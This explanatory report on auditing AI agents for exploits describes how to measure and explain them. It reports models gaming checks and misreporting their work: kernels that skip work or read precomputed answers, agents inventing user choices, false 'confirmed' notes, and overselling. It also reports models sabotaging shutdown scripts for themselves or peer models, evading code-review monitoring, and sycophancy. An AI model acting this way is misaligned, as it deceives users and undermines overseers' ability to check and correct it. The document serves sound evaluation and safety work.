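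The clock and the accuracy check also have to cover the same work. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a kernel that did its calculation in the first pass, whose output was checked for accuracy, and then did nothing in the timed repetitions. An auditor can guard against this by changing the input for each timed run and checking every answer. Listing the programs that ran on the chip also helps, because Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that some models write a new kernel but never call it.

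Physics provides another check. A chip can move only so much data and do only so many calculations per second, so

shortest possible time = the larger of (data to move / maximum data rate) and (calculations needed / maximum calculation rate)

If a task has to move 6 gigabytes and the chip can move 3,000 gigabytes per second, the task takes at least 2 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.5 milliseconds means the clock was wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work.

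In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) flagged kernels that ran more than 10 percent faster than this limit, or in under 1.8 milliseconds in the example. The check caught few cases, because most kernels that skipped work were still slower than the limit. So Hari and colleagues also had a language model compare each kernel with a description of the work it should do, and excluded kernels that only called existing library code. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, the average speed-up was 2.85 times after this filtering and would have been 5.34 times without it.

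### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

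Sakana confirmed the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company added that its system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust, and promised a revised paper.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they removed the flawed tasks, more than 80 of the 200, the average fell to 1.49 times. This comparison shows the effect of flawed tasks, but it doesn't directly correct the February figures, which came from an earlier version of the system.

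Some of the very fast kernels were correct. One multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on one diagonal, by another matrix. It ran 51 times faster than the PyTorch version, but much of that advantage came from the PyTorch version's inefficient method. Another kernel was 124 times faster on a task whose last steps produced the same number for any input. The auditor therefore has to examine the task and the baseline as well as the kernel.

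Hari and colleagues later reviewed Sakana's public archive of kernels. For each of 59 problems, they started with the fastest kernel listed as correct and moved down the list until their reviewing model accepted one. The model read 450 kernels and accepted one for 52 of the problems. By Sakana's timings, these 52 were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. This is far below 10 to 100 times, although the review covered only some of the problems and they didn't run the kernels.

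### METR's cases from June 2025

In June 2025, METR described how recent models had exploited flaws in its tests. In one task, which asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, the model's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. An auditor could have discovered this from the code alone, since a legitimate kernel needs only its inputs.

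Gabor and colleagues quote METR's finding that o3 hacked 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, but only 0.7 percent on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. For GPT-5, METR later found 18 cases in 789 runs on the two sets together, or 2.3 percent. The combined figure depends on how many runs came from each set, so being much lower than o3's rate on RE-Bench doesn't by itself show that GPT-5 hacks less often.

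A small independent study, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, ran o3 ten times on one of the RE-Bench tasks, and a language-model judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but a further instruction about the situation reduced the rate to three in ten. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but METR's 2026 findings show that reward hacking has continued.

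### Where these checks run out

Some work can't be checked quickly. An auditor can time a kernel in minutes, but an expert may need as long to judge whether a market analysis is sound as it took to write. A practical compromise is to pick a few claims at random after the agent has finished, then check each one thoroughly and look up its sources. If 3 of 20 claims have no support, the analysis is unreliable, though the auditor still can't say whether its main conclusion is wrong.

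Product checks also rarely show whether the system knew that it was taking a shortcut. The final files would look the same whether the refund agent weakened the test to hide the missing discount or changed it because it concluded that €49.90 was out of date. They would also look the same if a colleague made the edit and the change log listed it under the agent's name because both used the same account.

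False reports of success often have an innocent explanation too. Matter cites DeployBench, a test of whether agents can get software from research papers running. In 102 of 181 failures, the agents stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the whole task. Their claims of success were wrong, but an auditor can't tell from a faulty installation whether the agent believed it had finished.

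## Estimating how often exploitation happens

An auditor can confirm individual exploits by checking the work, but the router company also needs to know how common they are. It could respond to ten false confirmations in 100,000 tickets by apologizing for each one, but a thousand might mean taking the agent out of service. The number of confirmed cases doesn't measure how common exploits are, because it depends on where people looked. METR warns against treating the labels in MALT, its test set for judges, as a base rate, because it chose which runs to review partly by their unusual scores.

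### Correcting the flagged share

The share of runs that a judge flags isn't the prevalence either, because of false alarms and missed exploits:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

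Suppose a judge reads 100,000 of the support agent's runs and flags 3 percent. Its recall is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 2 percent. The prevalence is then

(0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 percent

That means about 1,282 runs contain an exploit. The judge flagged 1,026 of them and missed 256. It also flagged 1,974 runs that contain no exploit, so only about a third of its 3,000 flags are correct.

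The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. The next table varies only that rate, leaving the flagged share at 3 percent and recall at 80 percent.

| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 2.0% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

If the false positive rate were 2.5 percent instead of 2, the estimate would fall by half. An error in recall matters less here. If recall were 60 percent instead of 80, the estimate would rise from 1.3 to 1.7 percent.

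If the false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, the formula gives a negative number, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out is meaningless as a prevalence. This can easily happen when an auditor uses error rates measured on different data. With the figures for METR's best judge on MALT (87 percent recall, 5 percent false positives), the company's estimate would be minus 2.4 percent. The sensible conclusion is that the judge raises false alarms less often on support tickets than on METR's programming tasks, and that the company has to measure the judge's error rates on its own tickets.

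The correction changes little when the behaviour is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, for security weaknesses with a detector that had a recall of 82.5 percent and a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. The detector flagged 26.1 percent of the skills. The corrected figure was 26.5 percent, because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancelled out. If the same detector had flagged only 3 percent, the corrected estimate would have been negative.

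If a judge has low recall, a flagged share of zero can't put an upper limit on the true rate without labels from people. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge in live use on agents that handle transactions for customers. Its recall was about 20 percent, and in one part of the data it flagged nothing. According to the paper, the 20 percent refers to patterns of failure, while the correction needs the share of individual cases. A judge that recognises only one kind of exploit in five could still catch most cases if that kind is by far the most common. The auditor should therefore measure recall in the same unit as the flagged share, whether that is a message, a run or a customer.

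### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The company doesn't know its judge's error rates exactly. It estimates them from runs that people have labelled, and the interval around the prevalence has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance. In the terms used here, it is

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + P² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

F is the share of n runs that were flagged, and P is the corrected prevalence. The company estimated the false positive rate f from m₀ runs without exploits and the recall r from m₁ exploits. The 95 percent confidence limits are P plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of P's variance.

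Suppose people labelled 1,000 innocent runs and 100 exploits to get the figures of 2 and 80 percent. The limits are then about 0.2 and 2.4 percent, so the true rate could be several times lower than 1.3 percent or almost twice as high. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples, which moves the lower limit almost to zero.

About 97 percent of the variance comes from the false positive rate. Running the judge on another million tickets would barely narrow the interval, and labelling more exploits wouldn't help much either. The company should have its reviewers label more runs without exploits. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten examples of each type, and using the results to divide the remaining labels between the types.

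The denominator, recall minus false positive rate, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags runs with and without exploits equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable as J falls. It recommends reporting J with its own interval and treating every estimate from a weak judge with caution instead of looking for a better formula.

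### Two-stage sampling

An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions by having people read some of the runs that the judge considered innocent. In *two-stage sampling*, the judge first scores every run. People then read all runs with high scores and a random sample of those with low scores. Here is how this might work for the 100,000 runs:

| Judge's score | Runs | Runs people read | Exploits they found | Estimated exploits |
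|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| Low | 97,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 243 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,031 | 1,269 |

The reviewers found 5 exploits among 2,000 low-scoring runs, or 0.25 percent. If the same share holds for all 97,000 low-scoring runs, the judge missed about 243 exploits. Together with the 1,026 it caught, that makes about 1,269 exploits in 100,000 runs, an estimated prevalence of about 1.3 percent. The judge's estimated recall is 1,026 out of 1,269, or 81 percent.

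The weights are essential because the reviewers deliberately read far more high-scoring runs than a random sample would contain. Without the weights, the estimate would be 21 percent, which is the 1,031 exploits divided by the 5,000 runs that people read.

The least certain figure is the count of 5 missed exploits. The Wilson interval for the corresponding rate runs from 0.11 to 0.58 percent, so the judge may have missed between about 100 and 570 exploits in total. This puts the prevalence between 1.1 and 1.6 percent and the recall between 64 and 91 percent. The prevalence estimate is much more precise because most of the exploits are in the group that people read completely.

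Reading 5,000 randomly chosen runs would have given an interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 percent, only slightly wider. But the reviewers would have found about 64 exploits instead of 1,031, and the company wants to repair as many tickets as it can. An auditor who needs only the rate could read a random third of the high-scoring runs and use the time saved to read more low-scoring ones, which account for most of the uncertainty.

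The method also works with more than two groups. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using it to estimate how many rule-breaking comments a platform has missed. A classifier sorts comments into bands, people label a random sample from each, and the estimate weights each band by its size. Bands where almost all or almost none of the comments break the rules need few labels. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decisions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about sorting a model's answers by the model's stated confidence. The estimate is valid even if the confidence is unreliable, because answers are drawn at random within each group. Labeling mistakes can still bias the result.

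The sample of low-scoring runs has to be large. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of recall had wide intervals. In the router company's case, a sample of 25 low-scoring runs would have only about a 6 percent chance of containing an exploit.

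Every method takes more work when exploitation is rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the rate. To get a standard error of a fifth of the true rate, an auditor who samples at random needs to label about 2,500 runs if 1 percent contain an exploit, and about 25,000 if 0.1 percent do.

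### Transluce's study of coding sessions

The best public attempt to measure such behaviour in real use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce. It covers about 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. About 5,000 come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest come from Transluce's own staff.

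Transluce looked for two kinds of behaviour. *Overselling* means that the agent makes its work look more complete, successful or thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. *Monitor evasion* means that the agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. Neither is quite the same as an exploit as defined here. An agent can oversell its work when no score or check is involved, so the rates don't measure how often exploits happen.

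For each behaviour, the judge decided whether it was present, whether that decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent or with signs of bad intent) or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

In one severe case of overselling, an agent had to interview a user about a software project and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen replies came back blank. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new link on a web page as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. It had good reason to think the link was there, and the user could check at a glance.

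Transluce developed the judges in several steps:

1. Claude Fable drafted detailed rubrics from a short description and annotated examples, and the researchers edited them.
2. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge called severe, and compared the results with a small set of sessions labelled by hand.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe cases as a sceptic. It wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

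Claude Opus 5 served as the judge. The results were as follows.

| Source | Overselling, severe | Overselling, all | Monitor evasion, severe | Monitor evasion, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Transluce's staff | 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Transluce's summary says that each severe behaviour occurred in around 2 percent of the 8,600 sessions, but the table shows that this is true only of SWE-chat. For both sources together, the rate for each behaviour is about 1.1 percent. That average has little meaning because it depends on how many sessions came from each source.

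These figures are also shares that the judge flagged, and Transluce gives no recall or false positive rate to correct them with. Its checks sensibly focused on false alarms among severe cases, but they don't show how many severe cases the judge missed. If recall were 80 percent and the false positive rate 1 percent, the 1.9 percent flagged for monitor evasion would correspond to a true rate of 1.1 percent. With a recall of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, the true rate would be 2.8 percent. The finding that severe cases occur in SWE-chat at a rate of roughly 1 to 3 percent therefore seems plausible, but it isn't a precise measurement.

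The developers in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) chose to install a tool that records their sessions and to publish the recordings. The paper describes them as early adopters who may not represent other users of coding agents. About 69 percent of the data comes from one product, Claude Code. Companies with private code and professional reviewers could see quite different rates.

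One user accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for code review that the agents could break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would fall to a little over 1 percent. Ordinary confidence intervals understate the uncertainty when so many cases come from one user, because they treat sessions as independent.

A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one because its data include several reviews of the same scientific paper. Applied to SWE-chat, the method would draw users at random, allowing repeats, until it had as many as in the original data, then calculate the rate from all their sessions. It would repeat this 10,000 times. The interval would be wider because some rounds would leave out the user with 41 cases and others would include that user twice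 or more.

Missing sessions can also distort a rate. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of all sessions had failed completely, been abandoned and never been recorded, the average success score would drop from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100. An auditor can calculate a similar range for exploits. If 10 percent of the support agent's runs are missing and 1.3 percent of the rest contain an exploit, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 11.2 percent. The upper limit is unlikely, but the auditor can't rule it out from the available records alone.

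### Comparing models and months

Transluce also gives rates for each model in SWE-chat. It flagged overselling in 62 percent of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 percent of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. The Wilson intervals, 46 to 76 percent and 9 to 31 percent, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Transluce still calls comparisons between models unreliable because people used different models for different tasks, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve.

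Tasks also differ in how much opportunity they give an agent to exploit a flaw. Many of the coding sessions, for example, had no review to evade. Suppose 15 of 1,000 sessions contained monitor evasion, but only 300 were monitored. The rate is 1.5 percent of all sessions and 5 percent of monitored sessions. An auditor should report both, because the first may rise if a company introduces code review everywhere, even if the agent is no more likely to evade any given review.

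Difficult tasks probably make misbehaviour more common too. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the essay that inspired Transluce's study, Ryan Greenblatt says that the way he uses AI probably makes such behaviour more frequent and more visible. He often gives agents hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and lets them work for a long time without supervision. His experience is useful evidence of what agents do under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter misbehaviour.

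The work people delegate also changes over time. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent eight months later. Suppose that 4 percent of such sessions contain an exploit, compared with 1 percent of the others. The overall rate would rise from about 1.6 to 2.5 percent, even if the agent's behavior within each kind of session stayed the same. The auditor can check for this by comparing rates within each kind of session, or by calculating what both months' rates would have been with the same mix of sessions.

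*Wink* (2026) describes classifiers that tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in 10 percent of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 runs. The developers wanted at least 80 percent of the flags to be correct because they planned to base repairs on them. Multiplying the flagged share of runs by this precision gives a lower limit for prevalence. If a classifier meets the target and flags 5 percent of runs, at least 4 percent contain the misbehaviour. The true share could be much higher, because the classifier may miss cases. If the company later switches to a classifier that misses fewer, the flagged share will jump even if the agent hasn't changed.

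To avoid this, the auditor can run the new judge on a sample of old transcripts. But even an unchanged judge can make different errors when the model it judges changes. For example, a new support agent might write longer notes, which the judge might label less accurately.

To test how much this can matter, Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can exaggerate or reverse the difference between them, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the more accurate model scored clearly lower after this correction. In his simulations, a shared correction was worse than none when the judge's quality differed enough between the models.

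The router company should therefore have people label a sample of runs from each model and each period it wants to compare. Two-stage sampling includes this step, provided the auditor repeats it for each model and period. Labels can make both rates accurate, but they can't remove the effect of different tasks. Transluce notes that removing it requires running the models on the same tasks.

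## Establishing why it happened

After measuring how often the router company's support agent writes "customer confirmed the fix" when nobody did, the auditor has to find out what led the agent to write the note. The company needs to know the cause to decide whether to rewrite the manual, change the ticket form or replace the model.

### Rival explanations

Suppose the auditor has confirmed that a note on ticket 880 is false. The manual tells the agent to "confirm the fix before closing". The customer stopped replying after the agent's second message. The ticket form requires a result but offers only "customer confirmed the fix" and "refund paid". Just before the agent closed the ticket, the company's software sent it a reminder that it was behind its daily target. At least five explanations fit these facts.

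| Explanation | What happened on ticket 880, if it is right | Supporting evidence elsewhere in the records | Change to try in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | The agent thought it had to confirm the fix itself | New human staff misread the same sentence | Say that only a customer's message counts |
| Impossible task | The form had no honest entry for a silent customer | False notes occur almost only when customers stop replying | Add the entry "no reply" |
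| Pressure from the surrounding software | The reminder led the agent to close the ticket early | False notes often follow reminders | Remove the reminder |
| Habit learned in training | Training had rewarded the model for reporting success | The same model overstates its success in unrelated jobs | Put another model in the same situation |
| Knowing breach | The agent knew the rule and knew that the customer hadn't replied | The agent stated the rule correctly earlier in the run | Make the rule clear and provide an honest entry |

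Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model may have a habit of claiming success that appears only when the form has no option for an honest answer. An impossible task doesn't fully explain the note, because the agent could have left the ticket open or asked a supervisor. So the auditor usually tries to find out how much each factor contributes.

A knowing breach is the hardest to establish. Reasoning text in which the agent restates the rule and then breaks it is good evidence, though stated reasoning isn't always reliable. Without such text, the auditor can rerun the conversation several times up to the closing note and ask the model whether the customer has confirmed the repair. If it answers no every time, it could evidently tell that the customer hadn't. This makes an honest mistake less likely, but it doesn't prove that the agent considered the point when it closed the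 ticket.

### Replay with one thing altered

The records can show that false notes often follow reminders, but the reminders may appear mostly on busy days, when customers also wait longer and give up. A replay can separate the effect of the reminder from the effects of a busy day because the auditor changes only the reminder.

1. Cut the transcript shortly before the exploit and keep everything up to that point.
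2. Have the same model continue from there many times with nothing altered.
3. Change one thing and repeat.
4. Label all the results by the same rule, without knowing which condition each came from.
5. Compare the shares.

If the agent wrote "I'll mark this as confirmed" before the cut, nearly every continuation will contain the false note, whatever the auditor changes. With an earlier cut, the change can affect more of the agent's behavior, but the runs will also differ more from the original.

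Here are invented results for ticket 880, with 20 runs per condition and Wilson intervals.

| Condition | False notes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48 to 85% |
| Clearer rule | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39 to 78% |
| Reminder removed | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26 to 66% |
| "No reply" added to the form | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5 to 36% |

To judge a change, the auditor needs an interval for the difference between two shares. One common method, by the statistician Robert Newcombe, builds it from the Wilson limits. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, l₁ and l₂ their lower limits, and u₁ and u₂ their upper limits, then

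lower limit of the difference = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit of the difference = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Adding "no reply" to the form reduced false notes by 55 percentage points, with an interval of 25 to 73, so the form clearly matters. Removing the reminder reduced them by 25 points, but the interval runs from −5 to 50, so the reminder may have had no effect. With 100 runs per condition, the same shares would have given an interval of 11 to 37 points. The clearer rule made a difference of 10 points, but the interval of −18 to 36 is too wide to show whether the rule had any effect.

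The company should change the form, but the agent still wrote three false notes when it could choose an honest entry. The auditor could next test the new form together with the clearer rule. If the agent still wrote false notes, neither an unclear rule nor an impossible task could explain them, and a learned habit or a knowing breach would become more likely.

These runs all start from one ticket, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on other tickets before drawing conclusions about the agent. Testing many changes also produces false discoveries. If an auditor tests 20 changes that do nothing, about one will seem to have an effect at the 95 percent level, so a promising change needs a second test on fresh runs. Adding any sentence to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, so it's worth including a control condition that adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

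OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a real case of changing one condition. OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and measured how often its models answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did this far more often than GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI then noticed that some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the image was missing. It reported separate results for strict and lenient output rules.

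| Model | Answered with strict rules | Answered with lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

The output rule had a large effect on GPT-5.2 but none on GPT-5.1, so neither the prompt nor the model explains the result alone. Relaxing the rule shrank the gap between the models from about 55 points to 20, so OpenAI says that strict rules were only part of the reason. The remaining 20 points need another explanation. An auditor who had tested only GPT-5.2 might have attributed the whole result to the prompt.

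### Does the replay reproduce the original?

The auditor should first check that the unaltered replay produces the exploit about as often as the live system did, because the two rates can differ. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, replacing the old model's last answer with one from a new model, to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Their predictions across the GPT-5 series were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

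One prediction was much worse. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference from its live behaviour had to come from the replay. They found that the replay set-up caused most of their largest errors. They suspect the main problem was software that differed from the live version, and they have since fixed it. An auditor who skipped this check might have concluded that GPT-5.4 had almost stopped calculator hacking.

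Tools make replays harder. If the support agent pays a refund in a replay, the customer could get the money twice. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools when they replayed about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents. The imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only copies of network services. Another model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6 percent.

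The original run is useful partly because it contains the original errors. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misbehaviour. If the refund tool was down in March and works in the replay, the auditor may have removed the cause without noticing.

### The case of shutdown resistance

Google DeepMind used this kind of test in 2025 to re-examine a widely discussed result. Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, had given models a series of problems to solve and told them that a script would shut them down before they finished. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 initial runs. It also reports that three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs of a second test, which included the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down".

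Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, which had looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. They tested this by stating in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Auditors would do well to work in the same order, forming an explanation from the reasoning text and then testing it by altering the prompt.

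The finding supports the view that unclear instructions were the main cause of Gemini's behavior, but it doesn't extend easily to o3. In Palisade's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already complied every time it was explicitly told to allow shutdown. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI models that ignored this instruction, though a general request to allow shutdown is less clear than a statement of which goal comes first.

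*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extends the evidence to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The rate of resistance differed substantially between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This would be surprising if ambiguity were the only cause, because developers normally expect the system prompt to take priority.

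Another objection is that a model's resistance to shutdown could reflect self-preservation even if changing the prompt stops it. In the LessWrong comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reader argued that a model might be inclined to avoid shutdown because doing so helps with many goals, but not strongly enough to override an explicit order. Adding the order would then stop the resistance but leave the inclination. Another reader disagreed and no longer thought that the case study provided much additional evidence of general self-preservation.

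The objection applies to many replays. DeepMind's sentence both clarified which goal came first and gave an order. For ticket 880, an auditor could test these separately. One version of the rule would explain what counts as confirmation, and another would keep the vague wording but add "never write a false note". If only the second version worked, the agent had probably understood the original rule well enough.

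A later dispute concerns whether sabotage depends on prompts that stress how important the goal is. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language, and noted that businesses almost never use it in their prompts. But Dawn Song, whose team at two University of California campuses studied whether models protect other models, told Fortune that her prompts contained no such language. In 99.7 percent of those trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had a good history with. The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviour, but they show that an explanation for one kind of sabotage may not hold for another.

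### The software around the model

OpenAI has also reported that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can drop by a factor of more than 100 under its production harness (scaffolding) and system prompt.

A drop this large can make a replay misleading in either direction. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 1 of 100 runs with a bare research harness and in 1 of 10,000 with the production harness. An auditor who replayed a research incident 200 times in the production harness would have about a 98 percent chance of seeing no attack, and might wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke. An auditor who used the research rate to estimate the danger to customers would greatly overstate it.

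The comparison doesn't identify the cause, since the harness and the system prompt changed together. An auditor would also need to test at least the production harness with the research prompt and the research harness with the production prompt. Until then, it's safest to assume that the low rate applies only when the production harness and prompt are used together, and to check whether the company's own staff use the model without them.

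### Tracing behaviour to a reward

If a behaviour persists across prompts and harnesses but differs between models, the auditor should look at training. Developers often combine several scores, called *reward signals*, in reinforcement learning. To show that a particular signal taught a habit, an investigator would ideally establish that:

- the habit became more common during the training that used the signal;
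- training runs with the habit scored higher than similar runs without it;
- a model trained again without the signal shows less of the habit.

The last test, an *ablation*, is the most convincing and the most expensive. Public accounts of deployed models usually provide less than this.

**The GPT-4o update**

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and that the problem was clear by Sunday.

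Before release, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. However, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

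In a hypothetical example, an honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 from the primary signal and 0.9 from users.

| Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

Training favours flattery once the weight exceeds one third, even though the answers haven't changed. The example also suggests why the trial with users didn't expose the problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the new reward.

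OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. Returning to the old version removed the behaviour, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused it, but doesn't show that the thumbs signal was responsible. OpenAI doesn't describe training the model again without that signal. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight training runs.

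OpenAI could fix the problem without establishing its cause. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the effect, then on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good.

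**Calculator hacking**

OpenAI found calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser only to do arithmetic, in ChatGPT traffic. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the company's study of the GPT-5 series. A user who saw that the model had used its browser might have thought it had looked something up.

Williams and colleagues later took conversations from before GPT-5.1's release, replayed them with that model, and searched the results for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They report that this would have revealed calculator hacking before any user saw it. The result is encouraging, but they ran the test after OpenAI knew about the behaviour, and it concerns one fairly common case.

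OpenAI has published less about the cause. Its announcement of the replay method classifies the behaviour as reward hacking but doesn't name the reward. Rewarding browser use without checking what the model did with the browser would produce this habit. To test this, an investigator could find training runs with browser calls that only did arithmetic, then compare the scores of those runs with the scores of similar runs that did the arithmetic without the browser.

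The public record of the repair is also incomplete. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 percent of real traffic, down from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. These figures count reward hacking and lying about tools as deception, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for calculator hacking. GPT-5.4 still showed calculator hacking, which OpenAI now tracks as one of 20 categories of misbehaviour.

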